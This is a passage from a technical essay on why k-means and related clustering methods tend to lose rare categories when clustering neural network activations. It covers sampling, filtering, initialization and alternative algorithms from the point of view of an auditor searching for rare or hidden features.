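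Across 18 real datasets, mostly collections of documents, the coefficient for the true categories ranged from 0.03 to 1.95. When k-means ran with the correct number of clusters, the coefficient for its clusters ranged only from about 0.3 to 0.9. One dataset had 1,504 news articles on 13 topics, with 11 to 608 articles per topic. The coefficient fell from 1.50 for the topics to 0.39 for the clusters, and more than 60% of the topics were not the majority in any cluster.

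"Uniform" is a slight exaggeration, because k-means doesn't make the clusters equal in size. In three of the datasets, where the categories were already nearly the same size, it made the sizes more unequal. For handwritten digits, the coefficient rose from 0.04 to 0.57. Categories also differ in shape and spread, and k-means may well divide a broad one while combining two that are close together.

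Those datasets are small for activation clustering, and they have no more than 26 categories each. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) reports cluster sizes from a related algorithm, e-means, with between 256 and 4,096 clusters. It measures imbalance as k times the sum of the squared cluster sizes, divided by the square of the number of data points. This equals 1 plus the square of the coefficient of variation. The values lie between 1.17 and 2.20 on six datasets, so the coefficient is between about 0.4 and 1.1. The range that Xiong and colleagues found therefore seems to hold roughly with more clusters too. However, these results can't show how many rare categories were lost, because the clusters weren't compared with any true categories.

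Average-linkage clustering, a hierarchical method that joins groups according to the average distance between their members, behaves differently. Wu gives a range of 1.0 to 2.5 for it in *A Data Distribution View of Clustering Algorithms*, so the range for k-means reflects its objective as well as the data. Fuzzy c-means lets each data point belong partly to several clusters, but this doesn't remove the bias. It had a stronger uniform effect than k-means in the experiments of *Effect of cluster size distribution on clustering* (2020).

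There is less evidence from neural networks' internal representations. In *Hearing Lips in Noise*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) clustered the vectors that a speech recognition network computes for short pieces of audio. They set k to 40 to get one cluster for each English phoneme, or basic unit of sound. Some phonemes are much more frequent than others, and most of the cluster centres gathered in a frequent one, which they attribute to the uniform effect. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of six randomly chosen clusters, which illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. They then rebalanced the clusters during training.

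For some networks, the bias may begin before anyone clusters the activations. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) argues that several popular ways of training networks without labels, including VICReg and SwAV, are mathematically variants of k-means, and so favour features that split the training data into clusters of equal size. If so, a rare category might already be closer to its neighbours in such a network's activations, which would lower its merge cost whichever clustering method a researcher used later.

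### Where prototypes go when there are very many

Mathematicians have studied the same problem as *quantization*, approximating a continuous range of values by a limited set. The main result, *Zador's theorem*, describes how fast the lowest possible error falls as the number of prototypes grows without limit. Paul Zador worked on it in his doctoral thesis in the 1960s. According to *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (Boutoille and Pagès, 2026), a later extension to unbounded distributions had a gap in its proof, and the first complete proof appeared only in 2000.

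The theory also describes where the prototypes go. Let f(x) be the density of activations around a point x, and d the number of dimensions. Koyuncu (2020), in *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center*, gives the standard result for squared error, which is that the density of the prototypes is proportional to

f(x)^(d/(d + 2))

An informal argument explains the exponent. Let λ(x) be the share of the prototypes per unit of volume around x. There are then kλ prototypes per unit of volume, so each covers a volume of 1/(kλ). In d dimensions, the squared distance from an activation to its prototype is proportional to this volume to the power 2/d. The total error is therefore proportional to the sum of f · λ^(−2/d) over the whole space. Adding a few prototypes around x reduces this sum at a rate proportional to f · λ^(−2/d − 1). If the rate were higher in one place than in another,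 moving prototypes there would lower the total, so the best arrangement has the same rate everywhere. This makes λ proportional to f^(d/(d + 2)). The argument makes the same comparison, between the error a merge adds and the error a halving removes, at every point at once.

To see how the exponent affects a rare category, suppose C now has the same shape and spread as A, doesn't overlap with it, and still has a hundredth as many activations. The density in C is then a hundredth of that in the corresponding part of A.

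| Dimensions d | Exponent d/(d + 2) | Prototypes in C for every 100 in A | Fall in error when k doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 21.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 1.4% |

If prototypes were allocated in proportion to the number of activations, C would get 1 prototype for every 100 in A. C gets more than that in every row, so a rare category receives at least its proportional share when k is very large. *Distributional Clustering* (2019) treats this as a flaw because the prototypes don't have the same distribution as the data, but an auditor would welcome it. The advantage almost disappears in high dimensions, where the exponent is close to 1.

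An exponent close to 1 also explains the uniform effect. The number of activations per prototype is proportional to f divided by f^(d/(d + 2)), which is f^(2/(d + 2)). For d = 100, a hundredfold difference in density changes this number by only 9%, so all the clusters are about the same size. For d = 1, the clusters in A have about 22 times as many members as those in C. More generally, Graf, Luschgy and Pagès (2010) proved in *The local quantization behavior of absolutely continuous probabilities* that, away from the edges of the distribution, each cluster in an optimal solution holds a share of the data within a constant factor of 1/k. The constant factor allows for the 22-fold difference in one dimension.

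Their result also shows that the clusters contribute comparable amounts to the total error, up to a constant factor. In 1979, Gersho conjectured that these contributions become exactly equal as k grows. *Asymptotic local uniformity of the quantization error for Ahlfors-David probability measures* (2017) notes that the exact version has been proved only for certain one-dimensional distributions.

The right value of d for activations is uncertain. A vector with 1,536 entries doesn't necessarily vary in 1,536 independent ways, and *Fast $k$-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) cites growing evidence that high-dimensional data in machine learning lie close to surfaces of much lower dimension. The relevant d would then be the dimension of the surface. If activations lay exactly on such a surface, they would have no density in the full space, and the theorem would give only a limit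 of zero, as Boutoille and Pagès explain, which is uninformative about the error. Even with d = 10, however, C would get only 2.2 prototypes for every 100 in A, so the uncertainty about d matters less.

A more serious problem is that the result holds only in the limit of many prototypes. It assumes many prototypes in every region where the density is roughly constant, including inside C. With d = 100 and k = 50, the formula gives C about half a prototype, which doesn't determine whether C actually gets one. Adding enough prototypes to approach the limit is unrealistic in 100 dimensions, because halving the spacing between them takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many, or about 10³⁰.

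The formula also does not depend on how far C is from A. As the number of prototypes grows without limit, every category eventually has many of its own and the distance between categories stops mattering, so C gets the same share of prototypes whether its distance from A is 5 or 10. When k = 2, whether the distance is 5 or 10 determines whether C has a prototype at all.

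## How sampling, filtering and starting points remove rare categories

A category can end up without a prototype even when it is large and distant enough that the best placement would give it one. The calculations so far assumed that k-means receives every activation and, for the most part, that it finds the best placement. In practice, researchers often fit the prototypes to a sample, drop some activations beforehand and start from random positions. Some programs also move prototypes around during the run.

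### Random samples

The Qwen2.5-7B run fitted its prototypes to a random 4% of its activations. For a category with 10 tokens, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

| Tokens in the category | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 25 | 1 | 36% |
| 50 | 2 | 13% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.7% |

If 4% of tokens are sampled, a category needs 74 tokens for a 95% chance of having at least one in the sample, and one is rarely enough for a prototype. Sampling shrinks rare and common categories by the same factor on average, so it doesn't systematically change whether merging a rare category adds more error than splitting a common one removes. But chance affects small categories more. A category with 100 tokens has a 23% chance of getting two or fewer into the sample instead of the expected four, which at least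 halves the error added by merging it.

These figures assume that the researcher selects tokens independently. If the researcher instead keeps 4% of documents, and all 10 tokens come from the same document, the chance of missing them rises to 96%. Unusual behaviour may well be concentrated like this. The Qwen run did select tokens independently, but only after dropping documents shorter than 512 tokens, which removed any category that occurs only in those documents.

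Assigning all the activations to prototypes afterwards, as that run did, doesn't restore a missing category, because each of its tokens goes to the nearest existing prototype.

### Frequency filters and caps

Studies that cluster the activations of words often filter by word frequency too. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used clusters to explain individual predictions of BERT and similar models. They dropped words that occurred fewer than 5 times and kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word, because their hierarchical clustering can't handle very many vectors. They chose 20 because they assumed that a word has at most 20 different facets.

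The minimum of 5 occurrences always removes words rarer than that, whereas random sampling removes them only by chance. The minimum applies to each word separately, so it can remove a whole category if each of its words is rare. For example, fifty misspelled names that occur three times each would make up a category of 150 activations, and the filter would remove all of them.

The cap of 20 has the opposite effect, because it removes occurrences only from words that have more than 20. Suppose A and C from the running example are words with 10,000 and 100 occurrences. Without a cap, C loses its prototype, as before. With the cap, each word has 20 occurrences. Merging them would add 20 × 20/40 × 25 = 250 to the squared error, while splitting A would reduce it by only about 13, so C keeps its prototype.

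However, the cap doesn't protect a rare use of a common word. If a word has an unusual sense in 10 of its 1,000 occurrences, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of missing that sense. This is probably a bigger concern for an auditor than rare words, since a hidden behaviour can easily involve ordinary vocabulary. Yu and colleagues kept every activation of the special token that represents a whole sentence, so neither rule removes rare kinds of sentence.

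They describe their settings as in line with the earlier BERT study, but that study used different rules. Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 random sentences, or about 5 million tokens, from 359 million tokens of news. They then discarded function words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than 10 times. This removed frequent words entirely instead of limiting each one to a fixed number of occurrences.

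The sampling also made the lower limit stricter. A word with 100 occurrences in the full collection, all in different sentences, would appear about 1.4 times in the sample on average. It has a 59% chance of appearing once or not at all, which would exclude it from the clustering.

### Removing outliers on purpose

Some methods deliberately discard rare material. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, which looks for the visual concepts that an image classifier associates with one class. ACE cuts the images of that class into segments and clusters the segments by their activations. It then removes outliers from the clusters, on the reasoning that they are either meaningless or belong to concepts that appear too few times to form a cluster.

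The ACE paper uses the class "police van" as an example. Asphalt appears in almost every image, so its segments should form a cluster. ACE treats grass that appears in only one image as unrelated to the class and removes it. This makes sense for explaining what a network generally associates with police vans, but an auditor might be looking for a rare feature that changes the network's answer, such as a watermark on a few training images. *CRAFT*, a later paper on finding concepts, lists the information lost in this filtering step among ACE's limitations.

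ACE can also miss a rare concept before it removes any outliers, because it often runs on few images. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, samples 50 images per class by default. A feature found in 1% of the class's images has about a 60% chance of being absent from all 50. The tool divides each image into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments) and sorts them into 10 clusters. The average cluster therefore holds about 725 segments, while a single image contributes only 145.

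### Starting points

Even with all the data, k-means can miss a rare category because of where it starts. If C is at a distance of 10 from the centre of A, the best placement of two prototypes gives C its own. But k-means finds that placement in only about 3% of runs when both starting points are random activations. Usually both points fall in A, and the run stops with C sharing a prototype with the upper part of A. The squared error is then about 11,740. The best placement has an error of 10,000, but k-means can't reach it from there in small steps.

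David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii published a better way to choose the starting points, *k-means++*, in 2007. It works as follows:

1. Pick the first starting point at random from the activations.
2. For every activation, compute the squared distance to the nearest starting point chosen so far.
3. Pick the next starting point with probability proportional to that squared distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k starting points.

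An activation twice as far from the existing points is therefore four times as likely to be chosen. With C at a distance of 10, k-means++ leads to the best placement in just under 40% of runs. If a researcher does ten runs and keeps the one with the lowest error, C gets its own prototype about 99% of the time, compared with about 25% for random starts. Repeating the run helps here because the placement with the lowest error preserves C. At a distance of 7, the earlier calculation showed that the placement with the lowest error loses C, so repeating the run makes that loss more likely.

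K-means++ loses much of this advantage when activations vary in many directions. Return C to a distance of 5, and suppose that both categories have variance 1 in each of d independent directions. Two activations from A then have an average squared distance of 2d, and one from A and one from C have an average of 25 + 2d. If the first starting point is in A, the chance that the second falls in C is roughly

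100(25 + 2d) / (100(25 + 2d) + 10,000 · 2d)

| Directions d | Average squared distance within A | Average squared distance from A to C | Chance that the second point falls in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 27 | 12% |
| 10 | 20 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 100 | 125 | 1.2% |

These are ratios of averages. If we instead average the chance over all possible first points, it is about 14% for one direction and remains about 1.2% for fifty. C makes up 1% of the activations, so in fifty directions k-means++ is hardly better than picking at random. The centres of A and C are as far apart as before, but variation in the other 49 directions puts ordinary members of A almost as far from each other as from C.

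A common variant, *greedy* k-means++, draws several candidates for each new starting point and keeps the one that reduces the squared error most. This can make C more likely to be lost, because it again favours common categories. In the original one-dimensional example, suppose the first point is at 0. A second point on C reduces the squared error by about 2,700, while one at 1.2, well inside A, reduces it by about 5,100. If both were drawn as candidates, the greedy variant would keep the one at 1.2.

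Starting points also make a clear difference in practice for categories that are far enough away. *Small Is Not Dead* includes a test on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 100 common groups of 2,000 points, five small groups far from the centre and k = 105. When the small groups had 100 points each, k-means preserved an average of 2.7 of the five from random starts and 4.6 from greedy k-means++ starts. With 50 points each, the better starts helped much less, raising the average from 2.3 to 2.6.

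### Unused prototypes and revival

Some prototypes end up with no activations. This can happen from the first step if two starting points are identical. Every activation is then equally far from both, and a program that breaks ties in a fixed order always picks the same one, leaving the other empty. Language models do produce identical activations, for example when two documents open with the same words. K-means++ avoids duplicate starting points because a copy of an existing one is at distance zero and cannot be selected.

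A prototype without members has no average to move to, so it stays where it is and one of the available prototypes is wasted. The problem is worse for methods that update prototypes from small random batches, because a prototype can go many batches without being assigned any points.

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the activations at one layer from those at an earlier layer, using a limited set of learned prototypes. They note that initializing the prototypes with random activations can leave some "dead", or unused, and that k-means centroids usually cover the data better. During training, they also choose randomly among the five prototypes nearest to each activation, favoring closer ones, which makes prototype use more even. But even use isn't necessarily good for rare categories, because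 a prototype for a rare category should have few members.

Another solution is to move unused prototypes somewhere more useful. Standard k-means programs do this only for empty clusters. DeepCluster repeatedly clusters a network's activations and trains the network to predict the clusters. It also reassigns empty clusters, as *DDCL* (Cirrincione, 2026) describes. Moving a prototype with no members can't harm any category, but some newer programs also move prototypes whose clusters are small but not empty.

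The e-means algorithm has a rule called *revival*. Every five batches, it removes each cluster whose running count is below a tenth of the average and uses the freed prototype to split a large cluster in two. For a million activations and k = 50, the cutoff is 2,000 members, so a category of 100 would lose its prototype however far it was from the other activations. With k = 10,000, the cutoff is 10.

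*Small Is Not Dead* proposes checking distance as well as size. Its rule removes a small cluster only if the squared distance from its prototype to the nearest other prototype is at most four times the mean squared error per point. A separate clause removes prototypes that have received no points for two full passes through the data. Distance matters because merging a small cluster into its nearest neighbor increases the total squared error by roughly the squared distance times the number of points in the small cluster.

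This table compares the two rules on the same artificial data. Every run started from greedy k-means++, and each figure is the average number of far groups, out of five, that still had a prototype nearby at the end.

| Points in each far group | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-means | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| e-means, size only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
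| e-means, size and distance | 2.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A tenth of the average cluster is about 190 points here, and the rule based on size alone preserved no group smaller than that. K-means++ had found most of the 100-point groups, but revival then removed their prototypes.

On real data, the distance check made the most difference for the points that fit worst. *Small Is Not Dead* reports the average squared error of the worst 0.1% of training points after two passes from random starts. On Covertype, a dataset of forest plots, adding the check reduced this error from 3,710 to 41.8 with k = 256. On KDD Cup 99, a dataset of network connections, it reduced the error from 19,300 to 4,160 with k = 1,024. An auditor would benefit from looking at the worst-fitted points separately.

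The Covertype result depends heavily on how the data were scaled, though. The dataset has a yes-or-no column for each soil type, and dividing each column by its standard deviation puts the rarest soil types hundreds of units from the average. When every column ran from 0 to 1 instead, the distance check only lowered the worst errors from 1.49 to 1.48.

The distance check also made no difference on three sets of embeddings (vectors that represent images or text), which are the closest data in the paper to neural activations. It prevented no removals in any of the 103 runs. Perhaps those datasets have no isolated rare categories, but the check could also have missed some. For example, if A and C have variance 1 in fifty directions, the mean squared error is about 50 and the cutoff is about 200. C's prototype, at a squared distance of 25, would fail the check even though C is a distinct category.

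Switching revival off is a simpler precaution. On the datasets the paper reserved for testing, the errors after two passes were close to those with the distance check. On the embeddings, switching revival off raised the error by about 2 to 4%, a minor drawback for an auditor who mainly wants to preserve rare groups.

### Prototypes that collapse together

Prototypes can also become near-copies of each other. This is common in one kind of *self-supervised* (label-free) training for image networks. The training makes different versions of each image, for example by cropping it, and adjusts the network so that these versions match the same prototypes. It usually adjusts the prototypes at the same time.

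Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, counted the distinct prototypes in several published models, treating two as the same if the angle between them was less than about 13 degrees. DINO, a widely used model, had only 908 distinct prototypes out of 60,000, and CARP had 7,052 out of 65,536. When they tracked training themselves, two-thirds of the prototypes had already collapsed after 10 passes through the data.

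They think the prototypes collapse because the network and the prototypes share one training objective, and moving prototypes together easily improves the score without learning better activations. To test this, they fitted the prototypes to the activations with a separate objective, using a mixture of normal distributions, and the collapse disappeared. This is fairly strong evidence that joint training contributes, although the fitting method also changed. K-means on recorded activations doesn't have this problem, because the activations stay fixed while the prototypes move.

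Preventing the collapse improved accuracy on rare classes for CARP but reduced it for DINO. Arteaga and colleagues trained both models on iNaturalist 2018, which has about 430,000 images in 8,142 classes, some with very few examples. For classes with at most 20 training images, separate fitting raised CARP's accuracy from 42.5% to 45.9% and lowered DINO's from 41.9% to 33.1%. The researchers attribute DINO's drop to training settings that didn't transfer to this dataset. On classes with more than 100 images, accuracy also rose for CARP, by 3.1 percentage points, and fell for DINO, by 10.3.

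## Methods that choose prototypes differently

K-means loses rare categories mainly because its objective adds up errors over all activations, so better samples and starting points can only partly fix this. Researchers can also change the objective or the rule that picks the prototypes. Some alternatives ignore frequency. They usually find distant rare categories easily but have trouble distinguishing these categories from outliers.

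The running example is a useful test for these methods. Category A has 10,000 activations spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, category C has 100 activations at 5, and k-means with k = 2 does not give C its own cluster.

### Picking the farthest activation

The *k-center* objective minimizes the largest distance from any activation to its prototype instead of the sum of errors, so a thousand activations at one spot count no more than a single one. The simplest procedure is *farthest-first selection*, which starts with any activation as the first prototype and repeatedly adds the activation farthest from its nearest prototype.

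Farthest-first selection keeps the largest distance from any activation to its nearest prototype within twice the minimum possible for the same number of prototypes. Suppose that after k picks, the farthest remaining activation is at distance r from its nearest prototype. That activation and the k prototypes are k + 1 points, all at least r apart. With any other set of k prototypes, at least two of these points must share a nearest prototype, which is at least r/2 from one of them.

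If the first prototype is at 0, the second goes on C, because the most extreme of A's 10,000 activations is typically only about 3.85 from the centre. The second prototype stays there because the procedure has no averaging step. If the first prototype is a random activation, C gets a prototype in about 72% of runs with k = 2 and about 98% with k = 3. In the other k = 2 runs, the first prototype is far enough to the right that A's left end is farther from it than C is.

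The k-center objective would not have given C its own prototype either, because ignoring frequency doesn't help a rare category much when the common one is wide. The best two positions are about −1.6 and 2.8, which leave a largest distance of 2.2 between any activation and its nearest prototype, compared with 3.85 for one prototype per category. At those positions, C shares a prototype with about 2,800 activations from A.

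Outliers are the bigger problem in many dimensions. Suppose again that both categories have variance 1 in each of fifty directions. The average squared distance between a member of C and a member of A is 125, but more than a hundred activations in A have a larger average squared distance to the rest of A. The second pick falls in C roughly half the time, compared with about 1% of the time for k-means++, but most of the later picks would be outliers from A.

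### Exemplar Partitioning

*Leader clustering* fixes a distance instead of a number of prototypes. Exemplar Partitioning, the method that Rumbelow developed for language models, applies it to centred activations of length 1:

1. Take a calibration sample of activations and compute the distances between pairs within each batch. Set the threshold at the p-th percentile of these distances, averaged over the batches.
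2. Stream the activations past the existing exemplars. An activation joins the nearest exemplar if it is within the threshold.
3. An activation with no exemplar within the threshold becomes a new exemplar and opens its own region.
4. Stop when a full batch of 16,384 activations opens no new region.

The exemplars stay fixed. Rumbelow found that using running averages instead often produced enormous regions, which drifted towards the overall average and absorbed most of the activations. The method needs only one pass and no training, and the parameter p controls the level of detail. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, p = 10 gives 203 regions and p = 1 gives 20,295.

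In the one-dimensional example, p = 10 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.18 in ordinary distance. A ends up with roughly 30 regions and C with one. The first activation from C is far from every exemplar, so it opens a region, and the other 99 join it. C would get its own region even if it had only one activation. C could join one of A's regions only if p were above about 50, and Rumbelow's main experiments use values between 0.5 and 12.

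The threshold itself depends on frequency. In this example, about 98% of all pairs consist of two members of A, and only one pair in 10,000 consists of two members of C. If a rare category has a hundred activations in a million, only one pair in 100 million consists of two of its members. Common activations therefore set the threshold, regardless of how tightly the rare category clusters.

With fifty directions, this can be enough to lose C. At p = 10 the squared threshold is about 75. An exemplar from C then has about 10 other members of C and about 100 members of A within the threshold. Many of those members of A may be closer to another exemplar, but C could still easily be a minority in every region. A smaller p would separate the two better but produce a much longer list. Reading 20,295 regions at a minute each takes 338 hours.

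The stopping rule can also end the build before a rare category appears. The table uses Rumbelow's build sizes for the same layer. The last column assumes that one activation in a million belongs to the category and that these activations are scattered independently through the text.

| Percentile p | Regions | Activations processed | Chance that the category never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 | 71% |
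| 8 | 325 | 475,136 | 62% |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1,015,808 | 36% |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5,029,888 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15,089,664 | under 0.0001% |

Members that occur together in a few documents would be missed more often. A batch without new regions is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because 98% of batches contain no member of such a category. Rumbelow says the rule guarantees nothing about future inputs, and didn't test longer waits. One build on programming problems stopped after 13,755 activations, with 44 regions. If a category first appears after the build ends, its activations join the nearest existing region. Checking their distance from that region's exemplar could still reveal them.

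### Which regions to trust

The order of the stream decides which activations become exemplars, so another run on the same data gives somewhat different regions. Rumbelow proposes a score for predicting which of them will reappear:

D = log₁₀(n · c²)

Here n is the number of members and c is their *coherence*, the length of the average of their unit vectors. Coherence is 1 if all members point the same way and falls as they spread out.

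To test the score D, Rumbelow built five dictionaries with different stream orders at each of three percentiles, then matched regions between each pair of dictionaries by similarity. A region counted as stable if its average direction was close to those of its matches. The rank correlation with stability was about 0.68 for D, 0.62 to 0.65 for size alone, and 0.30 to 0.43 for coherence alone, so D predicts stability mostly because it measures size.

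This scoring is awkward for rare categories because a region of 100 identical activations gets a score of 2, the same as a region of 10,000 activations with a coherence of only 0.1. But Rumbelow also remarks that small dense regions are stable, because any exemplar from one is close to all the other members.

The remark seems right for a tight, isolated category, which the score seems to underrate. The members' average squared distance from their mean is 1 − c², so the mean of n members has a squared error of about (1 − c²)/n, or (1 − c²)/(nc²) relative to its own squared length. Rumbelow's nc² is the inverse of this relative error without the factor 1 − c². Omitting the factor hardly matters for loose regions, but at a coherence of 0.99 it lowers the estimated precision fiftyfold. With the factor included, five members at a coherence of 0.99 would rank above 200 members at 0.5, whereas Rumbelow's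 formula ranks them far below.

The corrected formula is also weak for small regions, because five members give a poor estimate of coherence and a region with one member always has a coherence of 1. Neither version of the formula distinguishes a rare category from an outlier. The experiment doesn't resolve this either, because dictionaries of different sizes leave some regions without a partner, and Rumbelow excluded regions that had no partner in any other build. A rare region that appeared in only one build could therefore be excluded from the test.

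Rumbelow suggests building a very fine dictionary and then dropping the regions with low scores. That may well remove noise, but it's risky in an audit. When Rumbelow looked for secret words in models trained to hide them, some of the regions that revealed the word had only five or ten members. An auditor could instead rebuild the dictionary a few times and keep any small region that recurs.

### Merging from the bottom up

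The early BERT studies used *agglomerative* clustering, the bottom-up form of hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The result depends on the measure of closeness. The studies used *Ward's method*, which merges the pair that increases the total squared error least when combined. *Average linkage* instead merges the pair with the smallest average distance between their members, regardless of cluster size.

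Suppose that three clusters remain in the running example: the lower half of A, the upper half of A, and C.

| Possible merger | Squared error added | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper half of A | 6,366 | 1.6 |
| Upper half of A and C | 1,731 | 4.2 |

Ward's method merges C into the upper half of A, much as k-means does. Average linkage joins the two halves of A and keeps C as a separate cluster.

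This indifference to size fits the coefficients of variation that Wu gives for average linkage, which range from 1.0 to 2.5. With k = 50, a coefficient of 2.5 could mean that one cluster holds 37% of the activations and the other 49 share the rest equally. But uneven clusters aren't necessarily the right ones. Average linkage can keep single outliers separate until the end, so it could easily use up its fifty directions on outliers from A while merging C.

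Agglomerative clustering also requires a lot of computation. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) compared Ward's method with k-means and with a hybrid that condenses the data by leader clustering before applying Ward's method. They used BERT models fine-tuned to label words, for example by part of speech, and always formed 600 clusters. They measured *alignment*, the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words belong to one linguistic category, and *coverage*, the share of categories that have at least one such cluster. These are the results for parts of speech in the last layer, with computational requirements averaged over the last three layers.

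| Method | Word occurrences | Alignment | Coverage | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not given | not given |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 9.0 hours | 14 GB |

Coverage is the more relevant measure for rare categories, because it counts each category once regardless of size. On the same data, k-means scored at least as high as Ward's method on coverage of parts of speech, and higher on two other sets of categories. Because k-means uses little memory, it could also process nearly four times as much text, which raised coverage further.

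The comparison supports k-means over Ward's method, but the two share an objective, and Hawasly and colleagues didn't test average linkage. It's also hard to tell why a quarter of the parts of speech had no cluster, because they counted only clusters with more than five different words. A tag that covers only one word, such as the tag for "to", could never qualify, however well the clustering separated it.

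They also repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, a larger language model, after removing words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. The filter halved the data, and coverage fell from 56% to 29%. The test doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of having less data, but it suggests that preparing data for a resource-intensive method can lose more categories than the method saves.

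### Letting common activations push prototypes away

He developed *equilibrium k-means* to counter the uniform effect. Every activation influences every prototype, with a weight that can be negative. The weight for a given prototype is

w = s · [1 − α(d − d̄)]

where d is half the squared distance from the activation to the prototype. The share s is the prototype's portion of e^(−αd) summed over all prototypes, and d̄ is the average of d over the prototypes, weighted by these shares. The parameter α controls how quickly influence fades with distance. Each prototype then moves to the weighted average of all the activations.

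An activation close to one prototype has a negative weight for a prototype much farther away, so it pushes the farther one away. In the running example, with α = 1 and prototypes at 0 and 5, every member of A below about 2.24 pushes the prototype on C away. K-means would move this prototype to 4.17 in the first step, because 62 members of A pull it down. In equilibrium k-means, the pushes from the middle of A balance the pull from its upper tail, and the prototype stays at about 5.0. If it starts at 4.5, the first step moves it back up to about 4.8.

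He tested equilibrium k-means on 20 datasets, including 5,572 text messages that BERT had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. About 13% of the messages were spam. Equilibrium k-means matched the true labels for 96.6% of the messages, compared with 64.5% for ordinary k-means. Putting every message in one cluster would have scored about 87%. The result is impressive for neural representations, although spam wasn't very rare in this dataset.

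He clustered those vectors using only the five directions along which they varied most, and discarding the rest could itself remove a rare category. C raises the variance along its axis by only about 0.25. A hundred activations in a million at the same distance would raise it by 0.0025, which would hardly affect the choice of directions.

The method also needs a good value of α. On He's artificial data, values above 5 gave nearly the same results as k-means, and values below 0.2 gave worse ones. He has no general proof that the procedure converges, though it usually did in practice. The datasets had at most ten classes, and He gives a running time per iteration that grows with the square of k, so a budget of 2,048 would be a very different test. K-means did better on some datasets, such as one of frog calls.

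An older method gives more weight to activations in small clusters, but this also gives outliers more influence, which makes the result sensitive to noise.

### Weighted samples

A *coreset* is a small weighted subset of the data whose squared error is close to that of the full dataset for any choice of prototypes. One common method draws half of the sample uniformly and half in proportion to squared distance from the mean. Each drawn activation is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling.

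In a 4% sample of the running example, uniform sampling would draw 4 members of C on average and this recipe would draw about 42, which nearly removes the risk of missing C by chance. But each of the 42 has a weight of about 2.4, so C's total weight is still 100. K-means on the coreset has the same objective as before, so with k = 2 the best placement still loses C. With fifty directions, the recipe would draw only about 5 members of C, so even the sampling advantage almost disappears.

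Vo and colleagues published a scheme in 2024 that changes the balance between common and rare categories. It runs k-means several times in a hierarchy, where each level clusters the centroids of the level below. Each centroid counts once at the next level, whether it represents ten activations or ten thousand. *MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater sound recordings, uses this scheme with 6,000, 400, 40 and 10 clusters at its four levels. It also resamples the recordings closest to each centroid, and repeats this ten times, so that later rounds of clustering use a more even mix.

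The theory for very large budgets roughly explains why repetition matters. If one round of k-means turns a density f into a prototype density proportional to f^(d/(d + 2)), ten rounds apply that exponent ten times. Suppose a category has the same shape as A but a hundredth as many members. In 10 dimensions, it gets about 2 prototypes for every 100 in A after one round, and about 48 after ten. In 100 dimensions, it gets only 1.1 after one round and 2.3 after ten.

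A rare category still needs a centroid at the lowest level. If 49 of the 50 lowest-level centroids in the running example lie in A and one is on C, it no longer matters whether C has 10 members or 100. But clustering these 50 centroids into two groups would again merge C with part of A. The upper levels mainly help with drawing a balanced sample. For example, *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) groups 3.2 million images into 50,000 clusters, groups those into progressively fewer clusters, down to 200, and divides the sample among the branches from the top down.

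Small clusters can run out of members during this sampling. Chen et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, found that samples of more than 1% of their tissue images stayed clearly unbalanced for this reason. This imbalance may not matter to an auditor if the sample includes every member of the rare categories.

### Starting with too many clusters

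Starting with far more clusters than anyone could read helps only if the later merging step keeps the rare categories. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* tries to ensure this by comparing local densities. Its algorithm finds the two clusters with the closest pair of members and merges the clusters only if neither of these members would look like an outlier in the other cluster.

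The check uses the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. The factor is about 1 inside a cluster and much larger for an isolated point. With 50 initial clusters in the running example, one contains only C. The members of C all coincide, and the nearest member of A is more than a unit away. That member of A would be an extreme outlier in C's cluster, so A and C stay separate. The clusters in the middle of A touch each other and have similar densities, so they should merge, though a few sparse ones at the ends might remain separate.

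The result depends on the initial clusters being pure. With only four initial clusters, C's cluster would also contain about ten members of A's upper tail. Both points in the closest pair could then be ordinary members of A, and the algorithm might merge C with A. A rare category connected to a common one by a gradual change in density would be at risk for the same reason. He also criticises such methods as slow, because their running time typically grows with the square of the number of data points.

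### Real activations as prototypes

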